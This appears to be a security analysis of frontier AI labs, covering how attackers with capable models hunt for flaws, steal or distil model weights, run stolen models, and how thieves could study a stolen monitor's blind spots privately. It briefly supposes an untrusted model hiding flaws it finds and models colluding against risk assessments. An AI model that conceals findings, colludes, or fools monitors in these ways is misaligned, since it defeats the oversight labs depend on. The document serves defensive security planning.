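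Attackers can also spend more. If extra spending is worth ten months of progress, an attacker whose model is six months behind might make up the difference. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model completed it in seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, 12 attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt by the stronger model. AISI puts the cost of a run with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, and at that price 12 attempts would cost about $1,000.

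But extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. On ExploitBench, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. With a budget of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Either way, a larger token budget would probably not have helped much.

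A state could easily match a lab's spending on the search for a way in. AISI estimates that one of those long runs costs $46 with GLM-5.2. The table shows how many runs an attacker could afford on the budgets RAND assigns to its security levels.

| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Runs at $46 each |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (SL1) | $1,000 | About 20 |
| Crime syndicate (SL3) | $1 million | About 22,000 |
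| Standard state operation (SL4) | $10 million | About 217,000 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker but costs only $1.19 a run. Woodward and Rogoyski report that China and the United States control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so China, at least, is unlikely to run short of chips for such runs.

Computing power gives a lab a real advantage over amateurs, a weak one over organised criminals and almost none over a leading state. The lab's access to its own network matters more, because it can attack that network as often as it likes. An outsider can safely make unlimited attempts only on a copy of what the lab runs, which usually means open-source software or stolen code.

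### Whether the best model matters

Some security experts think labs and the press make too much of the strongest models. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (mid-2026) that companies without Mythos could find plenty of flaws with the models they already had. A consultant at PwC advised them to focus on basics such as access rules and installing updates promptly. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Aisle combines several models, including open-weight ones it has trained further on security work.

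At most companies, a better model will mainly add to a list of thousands of known flaws that the company hasn't fixed. The same is true of many of a lab's suppliers, and perhaps of the lab itself during its first months of scanning. But once the lab has fixed the flaws that ordinary models can find, finding the rest takes a better model, and a state may have one within months.

The curl result covers one small batch of flaws in one program, so it doesn't show that Aisle's system is better overall. If well-organised weaker models really can match Mythos Preview, the labs' lead would be shorter than tests of single models suggest, because attackers can organise weaker models too. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

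### When a lab can't use its best model

A government can cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios reported that the government later let it begin restoring Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organisations. A strict rule like this could also stop a lab's own foreign engineers from using the model for defence.

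A lab may also hesitate to trust its best model. In July, OpenAI's research model was very good at finding ways through a network, but few security teams would want to give it unrestricted access to their own networks. Every week a lab spends checking a model before using it delays repairs by a week. If attackers are six months behind and the checks take two months, only four months remain for finding and fixing flaws.

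The lab could save some of that time by giving the untrusted model a copy of the code on an isolated machine and accepting only bug reports that other tools can confirm. The model might hide some of the flaws it found, but the lab would be no worse off for fixing the rest. This doesn't work as well for testing a live network, where the model needs real access.

Security also competes with research for computing power and staff. Computing power seems to be the smaller problem, since 10,000 long runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850,000. Staff are harder to find. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and it later said human review was slowing the work. Inside a lab, the engineers who can repair a training cluster are often the ones researchers need to keep it running.

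Speeding up research can improve a lab's security by producing a better model that extends its lead, but only if competitors don't speed up as well. Faster research also leaves old flaws open for longer, and a thief who used one of them to steal the new model would end the lead immediately.

### Giving other defenders a head start

A lab's security depends on software and equipment from other organisations, so it has a selfish reason to give them early access to its model, before attackers have a similar one. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and Brockman says OpenAI began limiting its models' hacking abilities to trusted defenders earlier in 2026 for this reason.

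A lab's head start has to last long enough for defenders to finish their repairs. Project Glasswing's first members had a little under five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If software makers took the usual 90 days to prepare fixes, customers would have about seven weeks left to install them.

Z.ai gave defenders much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company spent that time on safety tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to repair a website, but fixes to software that thousands of companies have to update usually take longer.

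Early access also leaves some defenders out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations besides Glasswing's launch partners, but independent researchers had to keep using public models. Defenders without early access get a comparable model on the same day as attackers, so they have no lead. These defenders may include the volunteers and small suppliers whose software a lab relies on.

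Giving more people access to the model would help them but would also create more ways for that access to leak, as it did through an Anthropic contractor in April. A lab can avoid some of this risk by running the model itself and sending the results to the people who need them, as Anthropic does for open-source maintainers. The lab then has to avoid sending more reports than the recipients can handle.

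Hardware makers have the strongest claim to early access to a lab's new model because their repairs take longest. But if a manufacturer needs 18 months to replace a faulty component and attackers' models are six months behind the lab's, access on the first day still leaves the lab exposed for a year. During those six months, the manufacturer can help most by privately telling the lab about the flaw, so that the lab can isolate the affected machines before attackers learn to exploit them.

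## What a lab loses when its weights are stolen

If someone steals the weights of a lab's best model, the lab loses its lead over the thief as soon as the copy is complete. The damage then depends on what the thief does with the model, how many flaws the lab still has to fix, and how soon the lab finds out.

### What the thief can do

A thief who runs the stolen model on private machines avoids the lab's account bans and monitoring, and can train away the model's refusals. RAND counted two leaks as irreversible, one of a Meta language model in 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

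The thief can also use the stolen model to search for flaws in the lab's software as skillfully as the lab can. What OpenAI's own models did to its research systems in July gives some idea of the danger. An outside thief starts without the lab's source code and internal documents, but by the time they reach the weights they have seen part of the network and may have copied code and passwords.

A thief with good engineers and enough chips could also improve a stolen model through further training, and the lab wouldn't know how good it had become. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition, which sells coding agents, further trained the open-weight model Kimi K3. This raised its score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own coding test, from 44.2% to 50.0%, close to the 50.9% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition published the result about six weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights.

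If the lab also uses the stolen model to review its code or monitor its logs, the thief can study the model's mistakes in private. Shlegeris's argument that an insider can't safely practise against a monitor would then fail, because the lab would never see the failed attempts. Attackers already practise against ordinary security products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against such products and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer recognised it.

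### Stolen access and copied answers

Outsiders can benefit from a lab's model without having its weights. They can use the hosted model without permission, or train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

| | Stolen weights | Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider gets | The model itself | The model's answers | A new model trained on the answers |
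| Ability compared with the original | The same | The same, minus what safeguards block | Usually lower |
| Can the lab see it happening? | Only during the theft | Yes, if it looks | Only while the outsider collects answers |
| Can the lab stop it? | Not after the theft | Yes | Not once the outsider has enough answers |

The group that reached Mythos Preview in April had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. Unauthorised use can do harm even when the weights are safe. Anthropic reports that criminals stole a customer's API key (an access token for the model) and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. They broke into a French retail chain in that time.

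Distillation is harder to stop because the distiller can look like an ordinary paying customer. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had named more companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and over 23 million to Moonshot. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

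OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

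The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Cognition published scores on four coding tests for K3 and Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 55.8% |

K3 was close on three of the tests, including one where it was slightly ahead, but far behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Because Moonshot also did a lot of its own training, these scores show how good a distiller's model can be, but not how much of its ability came from Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that how well distillation works depends partly on how many answers the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need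 a large set of answers or a training run.

The most useful material for a distiller is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which labs now hide or summarise. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also stresses that protecting exact reasoning is important for cyber safety.

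Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would have left Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges. The lower figure would be a real obstacle, but the higher one might not be, since it exceeds the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but a lab can't use any of these defenses on a model running on a thief's machines.

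Distillers also go where the safeguards are weakest. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. A lab that keeps its strongest model internal therefore has little to fear from distillation of that model, and anyone who wants it has to steal the weights. Rivals may still catch up by other means, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly did with Mythos Preview.

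### The hardware a thief needs

Labs don't publish the size of their closed models, so the best public guide to it is Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses only 104 billion for any one token. All the weights still have to be in the chips' memory, because the next token may need different ones. Memory therefore determines the smallest set of chips that can run the model.

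The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's files at 1,561 gigabytes. The official instructions call for at least one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and AMD says that eight of its MI355X chips also have enough memory. People have run K3 on older hardware. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup with 16 chips in two machines, and Hyperstack used 32 Nvidia H100s, which the official instructions don't list. Hyperstack's setup rents for $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started.

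At that price, running one copy for a year costs about $560,000. The table compares this with RAND's budgets for a single operation.

| Attacker | Budget | What it could rent at $64 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (SL1) | $1,000 | One copy for 16 hours |
| Professional hacker (SL2) | $10,000 | One copy for 6.5 days |
| Crime syndicate (SL3) | $1 million | One copy for 21 months |
| Standard state operation (SL4) | $10 million | 18 copies for a year |

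A single copy can do a lot of work. vLLM, a widely used software project for running models, reports speeds of up to 370 tokens a second for each user on 16 newer chips in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). One agent working non-stop at that speed would write about 32 million tokens a day, or roughly 24 million words. The chips can also serve several agents at once, though each would usually run more slowly.

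Running hundreds of agents takes more hardware. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip per hour, a 64-chip cluster would cost about $1.1 million a year, so a $10 million operation could rent almost nine for a year. Newer chips would cost more. A closed model could also be much larger than K3. If it needed three times as much memory, a crime syndicate's $1 million would pay for one copy for about seven months.

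These estimates assume that the thief can get the model working. K3's users had ready-made software and published instructions, yet one widely used program still failed on the 16-chip setup because of a memory bug. A thief would have to write software for a secret design, possibly with help from an employee or stolen code. This work would probably delay a state by weeks and might stop a criminal gang.

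Money is therefore a weak barrier, but the need for secrecy is a stronger one for criminals. A gang that rents chips has to put the stolen weights on another company's machines, where the provider or the police might find them, while a state can use its own machines. Selling the model to the public would take far more hardware, and Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. But Russia could still use a stolen model for espionage.

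### What the lab keeps

Flaws that a lab fixed before the theft stay fixed. If the lab spent two months scanning its systems with the model before the weights were stolen, the thief can't exploit any flaw the lab repaired in that time. This is a good reason for a lab to scan its most important systems with a new model before copying the weights to many servers.

The lab still knows its own systems better than the thief does, although the intrusion will have revealed some of what it knows. It can change passwords, encryption keys and the monitor's instructions, which makes any stolen copies of them useless. It can also change the network's layout, but more slowly. The weights are the only stolen secret that the lab can't make useless by changing its own version, because the stolen copy will work just as well as before.

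The lab keeps its computing power, but the most valuable asset it can have is a newer, better model. That model restores the lab's lead, can replace the monitor whose mistakes the thief has been studying, and may find flaws that the stolen model misses. If the thief still has a way in, though, they can steal the newer model too.

### Twelve months after a theft

This example uses invented numbers to show how these advantages combine. A thief copies a lab's new model in month 0, one month after the lab finished it. The model can find 600 serious flaws still unfixed in the lab's systems, and the lab fixes 100 a month. In month 4 the lab finishes its next model, which can find another 500 flaws that the stolen one can't. Other attackers get comparable models six months after the lab does, so they match the stolen model in month 5 and the next one in month 10.

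In the table, "old" flaws are those the stolen model can find, and "new" flaws are those only the next model can find. If the lab notices the theft at once, it closes the way in, changes its passwords and moves engineers from research to repairs, which doubles the repair rate to 200 flaws a month. If it doesn't notice, it keeps repairing 100 a month, and from month 4 it divides its repairs equally between old and new flaws.

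| Month | Event | Noticed: old flaws open | Noticed: new flaws open | Unnoticed: old flaws open | Unnoticed: new flaws open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thief copies the model | 600 | – | 600 | – |
| 3 | | 0 | – | 300 | – |
| 4 | Lab finishes its next model | 0 | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| 5 | Others match the stolen model | 0 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 8 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | Others match the next model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
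| 12 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether or not the lab noticed the theft, it has a better model than the thief again in month 4. If it noticed, it has already fixed every flaw the stolen model could find. Otherwise, the thief still has 200 flaws to choose from, and the last of them stays open until month 8.

One way to compare the outcomes is to count flaw-months. A flaw adds one flaw-month for each month it stays unfixed while at least one attacker has a model that can find it.

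| Case | Flaw-months over the year |
|---|---|
| No theft | 275 |
| Theft noticed at once | 900 |
| Theft unnoticed | 2,050 |
| Theft unnoticed, and the thief also takes the next model in month 4 | 4,050 |

In this example, noticing the theft at once cuts the exposure by more than half, and by more than three quarters if the thief would otherwise have come back. If the theft goes unnoticed and the thief does come back, the lab never regains its lead, even though it keeps producing better models and believes it is ahead.

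The numbers don't account for several factors. Without source code, the thief would find fewer than 600 flaws. The stolen model might find some of the new flaws if the thief trained it further, the way Cognition trained K3. An attacker also needs only one good flaw, so the 900 flaw-months after a quickly noticed theft could still allow another break-in.

### Whether AI defence is circular

A critic could object that using AI to protect AI is circular. The lab is defending its model with that same model, and the defence works because the model is better than the attackers'. One successful theft would remove that advantage.

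The objection is right about the dependence, but it matters only after a theft. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of losing its weights each year without AI defences and a 10% chance with them, and that a theft cancels the benefit, so the chance returns to 30% the next year. Over two years, the chance of at least one theft is 51% without AI and 19% with it. The dependence doesn't change the 19%, but it raises the expected number of thefts from 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.60 without AI.

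The objection is much stronger against a lab that relies on AI instead of other controls. If the lab had let those controls lapse because its AI seemed good enough, the yearly chance of another theft after the first might be 90%. The expected number of thefts over two years would still be only 0.28, but a lab that had lost one model would almost certainly lose the next. An unnoticed theft could lead to others while the lab's monitors continued to show no problem.

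A lab can partly protect its monitor by keeping it separate from the models most exposed to theft. Bearman includes models that monitor for anomalies or watch other models among the internal models that may need stronger security than public ones. A monitor that never serves customers can run on a few isolated machines, so a thief who takes the public model won't also get the monitor. But if the lab made the monitor and the public model from the same base, the thief could learn about the monitor's blind spots by studying the stolen model. A monitor from another developer would reduce this problem but might be weaker. Bearman also warns that a lab using AI to assess the risks of its internal models should guard against the models colluding.

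The best response is to use controls that don't depend on AI. An egress limit slows copying by the same amount however capable the thief's model is. Two-person approval and physical security keys work the same way after a theft as before. A thief might use the stolen model to find a flaw in the software that enforces a limit, which is a good reason to enforce it in hardware.

Early detection is a good reply only if the lab can notice a theft without relying on the stolen model. In the example, it cuts the exposure from 2,050 flaw-months to 900. But the reply is also circular if the lab's only detector is a monitor that the thief has learned to fool. Nor can the lab expect to discover the theft later from how the thief uses the model. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to particular companies through data about their requests, but a thief who has the weights sends the lab no requests.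 The best evidence is whatever the lab's machines recorded during the copying, so the lab has to keep those records where an intruder can't change them.
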